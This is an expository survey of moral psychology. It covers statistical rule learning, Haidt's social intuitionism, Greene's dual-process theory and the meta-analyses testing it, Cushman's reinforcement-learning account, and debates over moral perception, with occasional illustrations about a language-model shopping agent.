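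Words also let people correct their judgements. A person can ask whether her decision is cowardly, or how she would feel if someone else did the same. She can hold one consideration steady while she examines another. Words also let people combine what they have learned from different lives. Tsu retells Clark's example of a school where Muslim parents want their daughter excused from activities that involve physical closeness to boys, while the head teacher is inclined to let the girl decide. Neither side can transfer its prototypes to the other, so Clark thinks they have to begin by stating their principles.

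Tsu objects that the parents might tell a parable instead, which could well move the head teacher more than a principle would. But the school will also need an arrangement it can apply to the next family, and a parable is not much help with that. Clark himself gives a better reason for caution. He thinks every moral vocabulary hides some patterns while it reveals others. For instance, once people describe the right to refuse life-prolonging treatment as a "right to die", they have an argument for physician-assisted suicide that the older description didn't suggest.

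### Inferring a rule from a few cases

Children learn many moral rules that nobody states to them. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, point out that parents seldom explain such rules to young children and mostly say things like "no!" or "don't!" Yet people draw fine distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it. Some psychologists attribute these distinctions to emotions, and others to an innate moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that ordinary statistical inference can explain them.

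Suppose a child hears adults criticise three people for how they treated a man who had given up drinking. One poured him wine, one gave him whisky as a present, and one put rum in his pudding. The child considers a narrow rule and a wide one. The narrow rule forbids giving him alcohol and covers four kinds of case: pouring it, giving it as a present, cooking with it and ordering it for him at a bar. The wide rule also forbids standing by while somebody else does any of these things, so it covers eight.

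If the adults are equally likely to mention any kind of case the real rule covers, each example has a probability of 1/8 under the wide rule and 1/4 under the narrow rule. The probability of all three is (1/8)³, or 1/512, under the wide rule and (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the narrow rule, so the examples favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. Ten such examples would favour it by 1,024 to 1. When several rules fit the examples, the examples favour the rule that covers least, and do so more strongly as they accumulate. This is called the size principle. Intuitively, if adults also objected to standing by, it would be odd that nobody had mentioned it.

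If the child initially thought the wide rule eight times as likely as the narrow one, she would now think the two equally likely. If she heard the adults criticise somebody for standing by, she would have to drop the narrow rule at once, because it gives that example a probability of zero.

This assumes that the adults draw their examples from everything the rule covers. If they comment only on what people give because that is all they see, three examples of giving are equally likely under both rules, and the child learns nothing about whether the rule covers standing by. A learner who overlooks this will become confident without good reason.

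Nichols and colleagues tested the idea by showing people examples of rule violations in which somebody's action caused an outcome, as the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes. People extended the rule to other actions and other outcomes, but not to a person who failed to prevent an outcome. Ayars and Nichols (2017) recall in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough for people to infer this narrow rule. In the drinking case, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so a learner who was sure after one example must already have expected a narrow rule. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire this expectation because most of the rules they learn concern acts, though it could be innate.

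Partington and colleagues studied how people decide whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight violations of a made-up rule by members of one of two unfamiliar groups, and asked whether the rule applied to that group alone or to others too. Adults and children aged seven and eight judged the rule to be narrower or wider depending on the statistical evidence, while children aged five and six mostly applied it to everyone whatever the evidence. Both adults and children chose the wide rule more often than an unbiased statistical learner would have. People therefore respond to how examples are distributed, but they also have expectations about how widely rules apply, and in this experiment those expectations favoured applying the rule to everyone.

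### When people think a rule may be broken

Learning a rule includes learning when to break it. A woman in a long queue at a pharmacy might ask to go first because her child is struggling to breathe. Nobody taught the other customers this exception, but most of them would surely let her through. They would not do the same for a man who was bored of waiting. In 2022, Kwon and colleagues studied rules such as queuing and found that people recognise when a rule can be broken.

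Levine and colleagues (2024) propose that people decide whether breaking a rule is permissible by imagining what those with a stake in the matter would agree to if they could discuss it. They call this imagined negotiation a virtual bargain. People may do this with written rules, such as those of an organisation, and sometimes with unwritten ones like "don't lie" and "keep your promises".

If this is right, it gives generalists an answer to McDowell, who thought that the exceptions to moral rules are endless. A person can store the rule and a way of working out exceptions as they arise. But to work them out, she needs to know who has a stake and what they care about. The pharmacy customers, for example, have to notice that the child is struggling to breathe, so applying the rule still depends on much of what Murdoch and Blum cared about.

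A more artificial experiment, *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), tested what happens when a learned rule conflicts with something people already value. The researchers told 130 adults that kidnappers held two groups of hostages and that they could save only one. Each group appeared as a picture of a die with small figures of people inside its spots. The two groups were always the same size. Over 30 trials, some participants heard "correct" when they saved the group with more spots, and others when they saved the group with fewer spots, each holding more people. Under both rules, participants' choices followed the rule more often than chance by over three standard deviations. They kept applying it in 20 further trials without feedback.

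In a second experiment, the groups could differ in size. When the rule favoured the smaller group, people tended to abandon it and save more lives. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because a rule about spots on dice serves no purpose. People might be slower to abandon a rule against lying, because they understand it and others rely on them to keep it.

### Stated rules and narrow examples

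Clark and Hill both give reasons to expect that a stated rule will apply to cases unlike any example the learner has met. Neither was discussing language models, but their reasoning predicts that a model with the rule "before supplying alcohol, check for signs that the person has stopped drinking" should do better as a shopping agent than one that has seen only conversations about dinner. The model can apply the rule to a shopping order that looks nothing like a recipe, as long as it recognises that wine is alcohol and that a weekly recovery meeting is a sign that the person has stopped drinking. Evidence that stated rules give models no advantage in unfamiliar settings would count against this prediction. The prediction does not cover a model that never saw the rule but was trained with a grader that consulted it.

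The size principle suggests that examples from a narrow range will teach a narrow rule, unless something else sets the rule's scope. Nichols and colleagues argue that people learn this way. A language model may not, since training adjusts its parameters to fit the examples and doesn't require it to compare candidate rules. If it does, its developer could broaden what it learns by stating the rule or the reason for it, or by including a few examples from outside the range. The model might also have learned from pretraining how broadly such rules usually apply, much as Ayars and Nichols think people do from the rules they already know.

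More examples of the same kind could then make matters worse. On the view that moral competence is mainly noticing, another thousand conversations in which users announce that they have given up drinking would barely help. But a learner that followed the size principle, and treated those conversations as a fair sample of the cases that matter, would grow more certain that the rule applied only when somebody made such an announcement. The extra training would make it less likely to question the six bottles of wine.

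## The view that moral judgement comes from two processes

People often reach a moral verdict before any rule comes to mind, and only then look for a rule to support it. Many psychologists explain this by saying that moral judgements come from two kinds of process, automatic and deliberative. Murdoch, Blum and Herman could accept most of this. The two-process view adds a claim about what happens when the quick and considered verdicts disagree, and some psychologists also say which one a person should trust.

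### Verdicts first, reasons afterwards

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, tells a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France. One night they decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, they enjoy it, they decide not to do it again, and the secret makes them feel closer. Most people who hear the story say immediately that this was wrong, and then start looking for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception. They say the siblings will be hurt, although in the story nobody is. In the end many say they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. Haidt calls such people "morally dumbfounded".

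Haidt concludes that a quick intuition usually causes a moral judgement, and that the person then reasons to defend the judgement rather than to find the truth. He defines an intuition as a verdict that comes to mind with a feeling of approval or disapproval, without any awareness of the steps that led to it. In an earlier study, Haidt and two colleagues gave Americans and Brazilians stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants said that nobody had been hurt, but they usually called the acts wrong anyway. How much witnessing an act would bother them predicted their judgements better than what they said about harm.

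Haidt calls his theory the social intuitionist model because he thinks moral reasoning mostly influences other people's judgements. Your arguments may give me a new intuition, and my friends' disapproval alone may make me disapprove too. He also allows for two rarer events. Someone may reason privately to a conclusion that overrides her intuition, mainly when the intuition is weak and she has attention to spare. Or she may imagine herself in another person's place and have a new intuition that competes with the old one. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example did something close to this when she decided to look at her daughter-in-law again.

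The stories were bound to favour intuition, since Haidt and his colleagues had removed every obvious reason for disapproval. People may well judge a broken contract differently. Haidt offers the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact, and he says that it describes how people judge, not how they ought to. The model also explains little about the dinner host. Everyone who hears about Julie and Mark notices that they are siblings, so the story tests what people do with a feature once they have noticed it.

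### A camera with a manual mode

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene gives deliberation a larger role. *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings, such as "portrait" and "landscape", and a manual mode. Gut reactions are the automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning is the manual mode, which can handle anything but takes time and effort. Greene thinks good moral judgement requires both.

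The theory grew out of a puzzle about runaway trolleys. In the switch case, a trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. According to Greene, the thought of pushing the man sets off a strong automatic response, while the thought of diverting the trolley sets off a weak one or none. Deliberation favours saving the five in both cases, but in the footbridge case the automatic response usually overrides it.

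Greene therefore connects deliberation with utilitarian judgements, which favour whatever has the best results overall, and automatic processes with deontological judgements, which appeal to rights and duties. He says that people reason with explicit rules in the manual mode, yet on his account the rule "never kill an innocent person" mostly expresses a gut reaction. Someone who cites that rule in the footbridge case may be justifying a reaction they already had, as Haidt's participants did when they mentioned inbreeding.

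According to Dale's summary in *Neurons and normativity* (2020), Greene argued in a 2014 article that people facing unfamiliar problems should trust conscious reasoning more than their automatic emotional responses. Automatic responses come from trial and error, whether a person's own or that of her culture or ancestors, and there has been none on an unfamiliar problem.

Dale criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, which is hard to define precisely. Whether the footbridge case counts as unfamiliar depends on how we describe it. Hardly anyone has stood on a bridge above a runaway trolley, but most people have seen somebody get shoved. Kant's test had a similar problem with the case of the man who poisoned the water supply.

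### Brain scans and a search for fives

In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. They classed a dilemma as "personal" if, as in the footbridge case, the act would seriously injure particular people and would do more than redirect an existing threat, and as "impersonal" otherwise. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reports that personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with working memory. People were also slow to approve of personal harms, which Greene took as a sign that they had to overcome their first response.

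McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and overturned the finding about slowness. Some of the personal dilemmas offered no good reason for the harm, and nearly everybody rejected those quickly, which made approval look slow by comparison. In the dilemmas with a real conflict, approving took no longer than disapproving. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted that the original effect was an artefact.

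The scans alone don't establish much either. Researchers used them to compare two kinds of dilemma rather than two kinds of answer, and the brain areas involved also do other things. Quinlan and Cohen point out that one supposedly emotional network is also active when people hold details in working memory. In 2004 Greene's group did compare answers, and found more activity in a region associated with cognitive control when people approved of a personal harm. This is closer to the evidence that would support the theory, but the same answers also went with more activity in an area associated with emotion.

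Greene's group then tried interfering with deliberation. In their 2008 study, 82 participants considered difficult personal dilemmas with and without a distracting task. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* describes the task as watching a stream of numerals and responding whenever a 5 appeared. The distraction slowed people's utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones. This is better evidence than the old reaction times, as Greene says. But the effect was only on speed, and the researchers had also expected distracted people to give fewer utilitarian answers.

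The most striking evidence comes from brain injuries. In 2007 Koenigs and colleagues studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that helps bring emotion into decisions. According to Greene, the patients made about five times as many utilitarian judgements as the comparison group. So emotion probably does much to stop people approving of these harms. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2013) points out that a person may give the utilitarian answer because she reasons more or because she feels less, so the answer alone doesn't show that she deliberated.

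### What happens when people have to answer quickly

If utilitarian answers come from deliberation, few people should give them before they have had time to deliberate. Bago and De Neys (2019) tested this in four studies in *The intuitive greater good*. Participants first answered each dilemma under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots. They then saw the dilemma again and answered with no time limit. Many people gave the utilitarian answer in their first answer, so they had no deontological answer to correct.

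Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, found evidence that people who refuse the sacrifice are also intuitively sensitive to the number of lives at stake. Perhaps most people have two quick responses, one to the pushing and one to the five deaths, and the stronger one usually determines their judgement. Deliberation might then affect the outcome only when the two responses are about equally strong.

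In a larger experiment, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) made 543 people answer quickly and 559 others wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one Greene's theory predicts.

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction on moral judgments* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants in total. The experimenters had hurried people, distracted them, tired them out or prompted them to think carefully. Overall, people with more opportunity to deliberate gave slightly more utilitarian answers, by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). If answers follow a bell curve, a random person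 with more opportunity to deliberate would be more utilitarian than a random person with less about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

Even this may be too high, because small studies that contradicted Greene seem to have been harder to publish. One statistical correction for this brings the estimate to −0.02, and another, which tends to overcorrect, brings it to −0.11. Rehren's collection includes an unpublished Harvard master's thesis by Houston (2010), *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks*. Houston ran four online experiments with 686 people in total and found that neither distracting people nor hurrying them interfered with utilitarian answers.

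A defender of Greene could say that many of the 68 studies used the wrong dilemmas or failed to affect deliberation. In studies that used only personal dilemmas on which people disagree, as Greene had recommended, the effect was 0.05 and not significant. Where experimenters had checked that their method worked, the effect was 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21. This gives Greene some support, but the effect is still small and not significantly different from the effect in the other studies.

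Deliberation doesn't always lead people to favour the greater good. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms in Moral-Dilemma Judgments* (2023) reports that thinking about reasons made people more responsive to norms. It also reviews earlier experiments on time pressure, in which hurrying people made them less utilitarian in some, more utilitarian in others, and neither in the rest. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, now says his theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

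The difference between the two trolley cases has held up much better. Bago and colleagues (2022) studied people in 45 countries, and according to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, people in every country were more willing to sacrifice one person in the switch case than in the footbridge case. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in every country, although countries varied considerably in how acceptable people found the sacrifice. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) reports that people found the sacrifice less acceptable in Eastern countries than in Western ones.

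Awad's group suggested that the shared pattern comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms, but according to the 2025 paper, they gave no evidence for this. Learning could also explain the pattern, since people everywhere grow up learning that shoving someone hurts them. Greene once suspected an innate response to personal harm, but now thinks learning plays the main part. Either way, the surveys don't show whether approving of the sacrifice takes deliberation.

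### Do the dilemmas measure utilitarian thinking?

The philosopher Guy Kahane argues that we learn little or nothing about utilitarian judgement from sacrificial dilemmas. Utilitarians believe that everybody's welfare counts equally, which in ordinary life might mean giving a large part of one's income to strangers. Someone who would push a man off a bridge to save five people may care about the five as much as she cares about her friends, or pushing people may not bother her much.

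The psychologists Conway and Gawronski found a way to distinguish people who accept harm because it saves lives from people who just don't mind harm. They added dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more damage than it prevented, so that a utilitarian would reject it too. Suppose Ann and Bill each reject only 10% of the harms in the usual dilemmas, which makes them look equally utilitarian. In the added dilemmas, Ann rejects 90% of the harms and Bill rejects 20%. The method measures a person's utilitarian inclination by subtracting the rejection rate in the usual dilemmas from the rate in the added ones. Ann scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Bill scores 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, which means he is hardly weighing lives and mostly just doesn't mind harm.

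Rehren combined 12 studies that used this method, with 2,577 participants. Deliberation raised the utilitarian score by 0.11 standard deviations (interval −0.01 to 0.23), so even the better measure gives no clear support for Greene's view. Quinlan and Cohen also object that the method assumes people who try to weigh the consequences always give the utilitarian answer, so it would count somebody who tried and made a mistake as not having tried.

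Kahane also thinks that Greene confuses a judgement's content with how a person reached it. Kant held that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. This judgement is clearly deontological, but hardly anyone has it as a gut reaction. Greene and two colleagues replied in 2014, using an experiment to question whether the deontological judgements in Kahane's examples were counterintuitive.

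Rehren finds the objection about the dilemmas compelling, but notes that Greene's defenders can't easily use it to dismiss the disappointing results, because most of the evidence for the theory, including the brain scans, comes from the same dilemmas. Kahane and colleagues have since designed a questionnaire that separately measures support for harming some people to help others and impartial concern for everyone. In 2019 Capraro, Everett and Earp reported that prompting people to rely on intuition made them less favourable to the harm but did not reduce their impartial concern. If that is right, people responding quickly reject using others as a means, which is narrower than rejecting utilitarianism.

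### Stored values and imagined consequences

Cushman (2013) thinks it was a mistake to contrast emotion with reason. Anyone who wants to save the five must care about them, so the utilitarian answer involves feeling. The horror at pushing the man also depends on detailed information, since people object more when the agent uses his own bodily force and when the victim's death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Cushman proposes instead that one process stores the value of actions, while the other predicts an action's results and evaluates them.

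He takes this division from research on reinforcement learning, where the first kind of process is called "model-free" and the second "model-based". "Model" here means the learner's picture of how the world works, not a language model. We can illustrate both processes with the dinner host, using invented numbers.

Suppose the host once filled an empty glass and the guest was pleased, which we count as a reward of 1. He had given filling glasses a value of 0, so his prediction was off by 1. He corrects the value by a fraction of the error, say a fifth, which makes it 0.2. When the next guest is pleased, the error is 0.8 and the value rises to 0.36. After twenty pleased guests it is about 0.99. Leaving a glass empty still has a value of 0. At the next dinner he sees an empty glass, compares 0.99 with 0, and pours, without having to remember the earlier guests or predict how this one will react.

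If he works out the consequences instead, he has to consider how this guest will feel. Suppose he has seen the hand over the glass and thinks there is a 70% chance that she has given up drinking. We count pouring as −10 if she has and 1 if she hasn't, and not pouring as 0. The expected value of pouring is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 1 = −6.7, which is much worse than not pouring, so he puts the bottle down.

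But suppose he hasn't noticed the hand and puts the chance at 1%. The expected value is then 0.01 × (−10) + 0.99 × 1 = 0.89, so he pours the wine even after careful thought. Deliberation can correct a habit only if the person has noticed the relevant fact or thinks to look for it.

There is good evidence that animals and people store values for actions. Experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, fed them until they lost interest in eating, and then returned them to the lever. The rats kept pressing under some conditions but not others, which suggests that rats can use both processes. In a study by Cushman and colleagues, people performed pretend harms such as shooting someone with a fake gun. They knew that nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched somebody else do the same thing. This constriction is a bodily sign of aversion.

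Another study connects this aversion with moral judgement. Participants said how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about seeing a football player break his leg. Being upset by actions like the stage stabbing strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person to save several, even when participants answered the two sets of questions two years apart, while being upset by injuries predicted it weakly or not at all. Cushman's theory also offers an explanation of why people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote, since withholding it involves no action with a stored value.

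The two processes also affect each other. Advice and observation can change the value a person gives to an action, so a rule she hears from others may eventually become a habit. Cushman also cites evidence that the process behind habits helps determine which rules come to mind, so a person may need good habits to start deliberating. A poker player, for example, should think of suppressing his emotions during the game but not over beers afterwards. Perhaps the dinner host failed to think of his rule about alcohol because thinking of it at a noisy table had never benefited him.

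### Intuition as something learned

Railton (2014) argues in *The affective dog and its rational tale* that psychologists have underrated intuition. He imagines a defence attorney who has presented overwhelming evidence in a murder trial but has a growing feeling that she is losing the jury. She can't say why. She gives up her usual detached manner, speaks to the jurors from conviction, and wins. Her feeling draws on years of experience that she couldn't put into words. It is neither a reflex nor a piece of reasoning, and she thinks hard about what to do with it.

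Railton also defends the people who condemn Julie and Mark. He argues that the siblings risked their relationship and that things turned out well only by luck. People may have sensed the danger without being able to name it. This is a fair criticism of how much Haidt drew from dumbfounding, but this explanation doesn't cover every case, since it is hard to find a comparable danger in eating a dead dog.

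Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, replies that he and Railton disagree mainly about emphasis. An intuition can be flexible while a person is learning it but inflexible when she uses it. For example, you can decide to push the man off the footbridge despite your horror, but you can't make the horror go away. Greene adds that good intuitions have to be learned from a representative set of cases. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba. Good intuitions also need feedback that reflects the right values, since someone whose instructor doesn't know which fish are worth catching will fish badly anywhere.

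The dinner host's training fails on both counts. Nearly all his guests have wanted wine, and those who didn't were probably too polite to complain. Railton could accept this, since he claims only that intuitions can be good guides. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*) makes the related objection that a philosopher who relies on an intuition must still give some reason to trust it, however sophisticated the learning behind it.

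### Habits in new places

The two-process view predicts that responses trained on familiar cases will go wrong in unfamiliar ones, and that deliberation will correct these errors. Greene says roughly this about people, but extending it to language models is an inference.

The human evidence supports the first half fairly well. The rat and fake-gun studies show that a learned response can outlast the consequences that produced it. It is harder to say how often this leads people into moral error, because that requires cases with a known right answer. The footbridge case isn't one, since people who refuse to push may be right.

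Support for the second half is much weaker. Giving people more opportunity to deliberate barely changes their answers to the dilemmas, and a bigger change wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. De Neys (2020) warns in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* against assuming that deliberation is correct by definition. The experiments also gave participants every relevant fact in a short description, so they couldn't discover new ones by deliberating. Deliberation might help more at a crowded dinner table, where a person who stops to think may also look around and notice something they had missed.

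Suppose the shopping agent is a language model that was rewarded in training for promptly repeating past orders. Reinforcement learning strengthens that behaviour much as the pleased guests strengthened the host's habit. The trained model may still be able to predict consequences, so the training method doesn't show which of Cushman's processes the model resembles. If the prediction holds, the agent will order the six bottles of wine when it acts at once, but will often stop to check if it first writes out whom the order is for and what might have changed since last year.

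If Haidt's model applies, the agent might instead write several sensible paragraphs defending the order it was going to place anyway. A second AI model that challenged the order would then help more than giving the agent longer to think.

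## Do people perceive moral features or infer them?

People reach many moral verdicts without any sense of working them out. In a well-known example from 1977, the philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined turning a corner and seeing young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. He wrote that you don't need to conclude that this is wrong, because you can see that it is.

Philosophers agree that you see the gasoline and the flames, that the sight leads you to think the act wrong, and that someone with a different upbringing might react differently. They disagree about whether you also literally perceive the wrongness or infer it in a step too quick to notice. A belief that comes from perception may need no further support, but an inferred belief is only as good as the beliefs behind it, and other people can ask what those are.

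### Seeing a wrong by seeing what makes it wrong

A dog can watch a stabbing without seeing its wrongness. In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) tries to explain how a person could see it. He starts from the point that a wrong act is wrong because of its other features, such as being a lie or a stabbing, and he thinks we perceive the wrongness by perceiving those features. He compares this to greeting someone by raising your hand. You really do greet her, although the only movement you make is raising your hand.

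Suppose aid workers are handing out food, and a family smaller than the others in the queue gets a larger box. You see the boxes and the families, and you also feel that the distribution doesn't fit what people need. On Audi's account, that feeling merges with the sight, and together they make up your perception of the injustice. He likens it to hearing a melody in wind howling through open drainpipes. He doesn't claim that injustice has a colour or a shape, so critics who object that wrongness doesn't look like anything are disputing a claim he doesn't make.

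What people perceive in this way depends on what they know. In another of Audi's examples, a babysitter eats the last piece of chocolate cake and later accuses a child of eating it. Someone who saw the babysitter eat the cake hears the accusation as a wrong. A parent who has just come home hears the same words without perceiving the wrong, and may scold the child.

Audi says that the witness's awareness of the wrong is a direct response, not an inference from what she saw earlier. By this he means only that her belief doesn't depend on other beliefs for its justification. He sets no limits on what her brain may do before she forms that belief. Measurements of how fast people respond to moral content therefore can't refute his view or do much to support it.

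### Norma, Alex and the physicist

Preston Werner defends the bolder claim that perceptual experience itself can represent an act as bad. He uses a method from the philosophy of perception. After someone learns to recognise pine trees, a wood looks different to her, although the same colours and shapes reach her eyes. Some philosophers conclude that she now sees the trees as pines. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, constructs an argument of this kind for moral perception, close to Werner's, and then criticises it.

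Norma and Alex see and hear the same things as the hoodlums burn the cat. Norma feels revulsion, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex has a disorder that prevents him from sharing a suffering creature's feelings. He can tell from the cat's cries that it is in pain, and he knows the moral norms, so he infers that the act is bad. Their experiences clearly feel different, and Werner's explanation would be that Norma perceives the badness and Alex doesn't. Two other similarities between Norma's reaction and perception support this explanation. She seldom has the reaction unless something bad is happening, and it leads her straight to a belief.

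Väyrynen replies with the case of Marie, a physicist. She sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and it strikes her at once that a proton has gone by. Her reaction is as reliable as Norma's and leads as directly to a belief, yet we would hesitate to say that a proton appears in her visual experience. Her reaction is better described as a trained, habitual scientific judgement, and Norma's may be a moral judgement of the same kind.

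On this account, Norma already believes that causing pointless suffering is wrong. That belief has helped shape her feelings, so the sight of the cat sets off both her revulsion and the thought that the act is bad. Väyrynen calls this an implicit inference or some other habitual step in thought. She can make it without being aware of it and may be unable to state its premises. Alex reaches the same verdict more slowly and without the revulsion.

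Väyrynen prefers this explanation because it is simpler and covers more cases. Everyone already accepts that people have feelings and make quick inferences without noticing. A photograph of a street child can also strike us as terrible, and so can a hit-and-run that we only imagine or hear about. We seem to use the same ability in all these cases, even when we don't perceive the event.

He also considers how people check their reactions. If you suspect that one line only looks longer than another, you measure them. If you can't help feeling that an act is wrong but aren't sure, you usually look for a fact you overlooked or imagine the situation from someone else's point of view, which is how people check a conclusion. Even the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example examined her own motives before she looked again at D.

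Väyrynen seems to have a stronger case than Werner. It is less clear how far he disagrees with Audi. Väyrynen allows that the step may be less like reasoning and more like recognising a pattern that one can't describe, and he notes that Audi doesn't claim that wrongness is part of the content of perceptual experience. If the witness to the babysitter's lie recognises a pattern without going through any premises, both could accept that description, and would differ mainly over whether her belief needs the support of her other beliefs.

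Hutton's objection about the reader of a book on slavery fits well with Väyrynen's point about photographs and imagined cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hutton thinks emotion justifies the reader's belief that slavery is wrong, just as it justifies the moral beliefs of people who witness wrongs directly. Wodak makes a similar argument for intuition. A defender of moral perception can consistently reply that only some moral beliefs come from perception, but then needs a separate explanation for everything people learn about right and wrong from books. Hutton's own proposal doesn't easily explain Alex, who feels very little but still seems to know that burning the cat is bad.

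If Väyrynen is right, a learner that only reads could in principle have the ability that matters. He isn't writing about language models, so this is an inference from his account. The learner would still need the right background beliefs and a lot of practice in applying them. In people, feelings also help make the step immediate, and it isn't clear what would do this in a model.

### Attention without moral content

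Vance and Werner (2022) suggest, more modestly, that a morally sensitive person's attention is tuned to features that matter morally, so that these stand out to her. She need not perceive them as moral. In Blum's subway example, Joan would notice the woman's struggle with her bags before anything else, but her visual experience would contain only a woman, two bags and some signs of strain. Toribio (2024) contrasts this proposal with the view that experience represents moral properties.

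This is close to what moral salience means, and it avoids the question of what wrongness looks like. But attention alone doesn't make Joan's perception moral. A pickpocket on the same train might notice the woman even sooner, because both her hands are full. Vance and Werner need to add that concern for other people has shaped Joan's attention, which would mean that much of her moral competence lies in that concern.

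Their view has the advantage that psychologists can test part of it. If moral concerns tune attention, people should become aware of morally relevant things more easily than of comparable things that don't matter morally. One experiment that seems to support this used binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer's experience switches between them. Neutral faces stayed in view longer when viewers had heard something bad about the person, such as that he told a racist joke at a party. But most of the debate has been about words.

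### Words at the edge of awareness

In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) flashed strings of letters on a screen and asked people whether each one was a word. Some of the words were related to morality, such as "kill", "should" and "just", while others were not, such as "die", "could" and "even". The two lists had the same average length and were equally common in English. People correctly identified the moral words more often, but only when the letters appeared for about 40 to 60 milliseconds. They could hardly see anything shown more briefly, and they recognised nearly every word shown for longer.

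The same researchers used the task again in *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016). In the first experiment, 79 students saw each string for 40 milliseconds, followed by a row of ampersands to cut off processing. They recognised 63% of the moral words and 58% of the others. In the second, 85 students saw strings for between 20 and 100 milliseconds. They recognised 75% of the moral words and 67% of the others at 40 to 60 milliseconds, but there was no reliable difference at other durations. The advantage is real but modest, about five to eight extra words in every hundred.

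Emotion is an obvious alternative explanation. "Kill" and "die" are both unpleasant words, but other people rated the moral words as more arousing and more extreme. The effect remained after statistically controlling for these ratings, which counts against the emotional explanation if the ratings captured the relevant emotional differences.

A person doing this task may also press the "word" key without knowing which word it was. Even someone who recognises the word may not have registered anything moral, because "just" is a moral word in "a just war" but not in "just a minute".

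In their 2016 experiments, Gantman and Van Bavel tried to show that the effect depends on what people want. Before the word task, participants studied a crime-prevention poster with the faces of 11 wanted murderers. The word "arrested" ran across two of the faces on one version and eight on the other. People who saw two arrests recognised 61% of the moral words and 53% of the non-moral words, while people who saw eight recognised 65% and 62%. The second experiment, which used a newspaper story about a killer whom the police either had or had not caught, produced a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that an unsatisfied desire for justice makes moral words easier to detect.

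The evidence for this is weak. Both results were of borderline statistical significance. In the poster experiment, the researchers also analysed 39 participants, decided the sample was too small, and added 40 more. Testing once halfway and once at the end, and accepting a positive result at either point, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 8%.

### Morality and pajamas

Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl thought that the basic effect had nothing to do with morality. In *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas* (2015), they used a longer list of moral words, including "adultery" and "felony", and found that people again identified moral words more often than other words. They then found the same kind of advantage for words about clothing and transport.

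Firestone and Scholl pointed out that the moral words were more closely related to one another than the comparison words were. Reading "crime" makes "law" easier to recognise a moment later because memory links the two, an effect called semantic priming. Reading "even" doesn't make "could" easier to recognise. If priming explains the result, the moral words had an advantage because people saw so many of them in one sitting. This criticism was part of a wider argument that Firestone and Scholl made in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016). They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of beliefs, desires and other mental states on what people see, and argued that none of them gave compelling evidence.

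Gantman and Van Bavel replied that similar results can have different causes. Firestone and Scholl had compared the results of their moral, clothing and transport experiments without assigning people to them at random. They had shown that seeing one clothing or transport word helped people recognise the next, but hadn't reported the same figures for moral words. It also isn't obvious that seeing "kill" helps people recognise "just", since the words have little in common besides morality. Gantman and Van Bavel accepted that memory for meaning plays some part. They also don't think morality is unique, and would expect hungry people to detect food words more easily.

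They also tried to test priming directly by estimating the effect on the first trial, when no earlier moral word could have helped. The advantage for moral words remained among people who had seen the poster with few arrests, but not among those who had seen the other poster. This does not settle the question, because only a minority of participants can have had a moral word on their first trial, so the estimate relies on data from the rest of the session. If priming began within the first few words, the estimate could easily miss it. Showing each person a single moral word among many unrelated ones would be a more convincing test.

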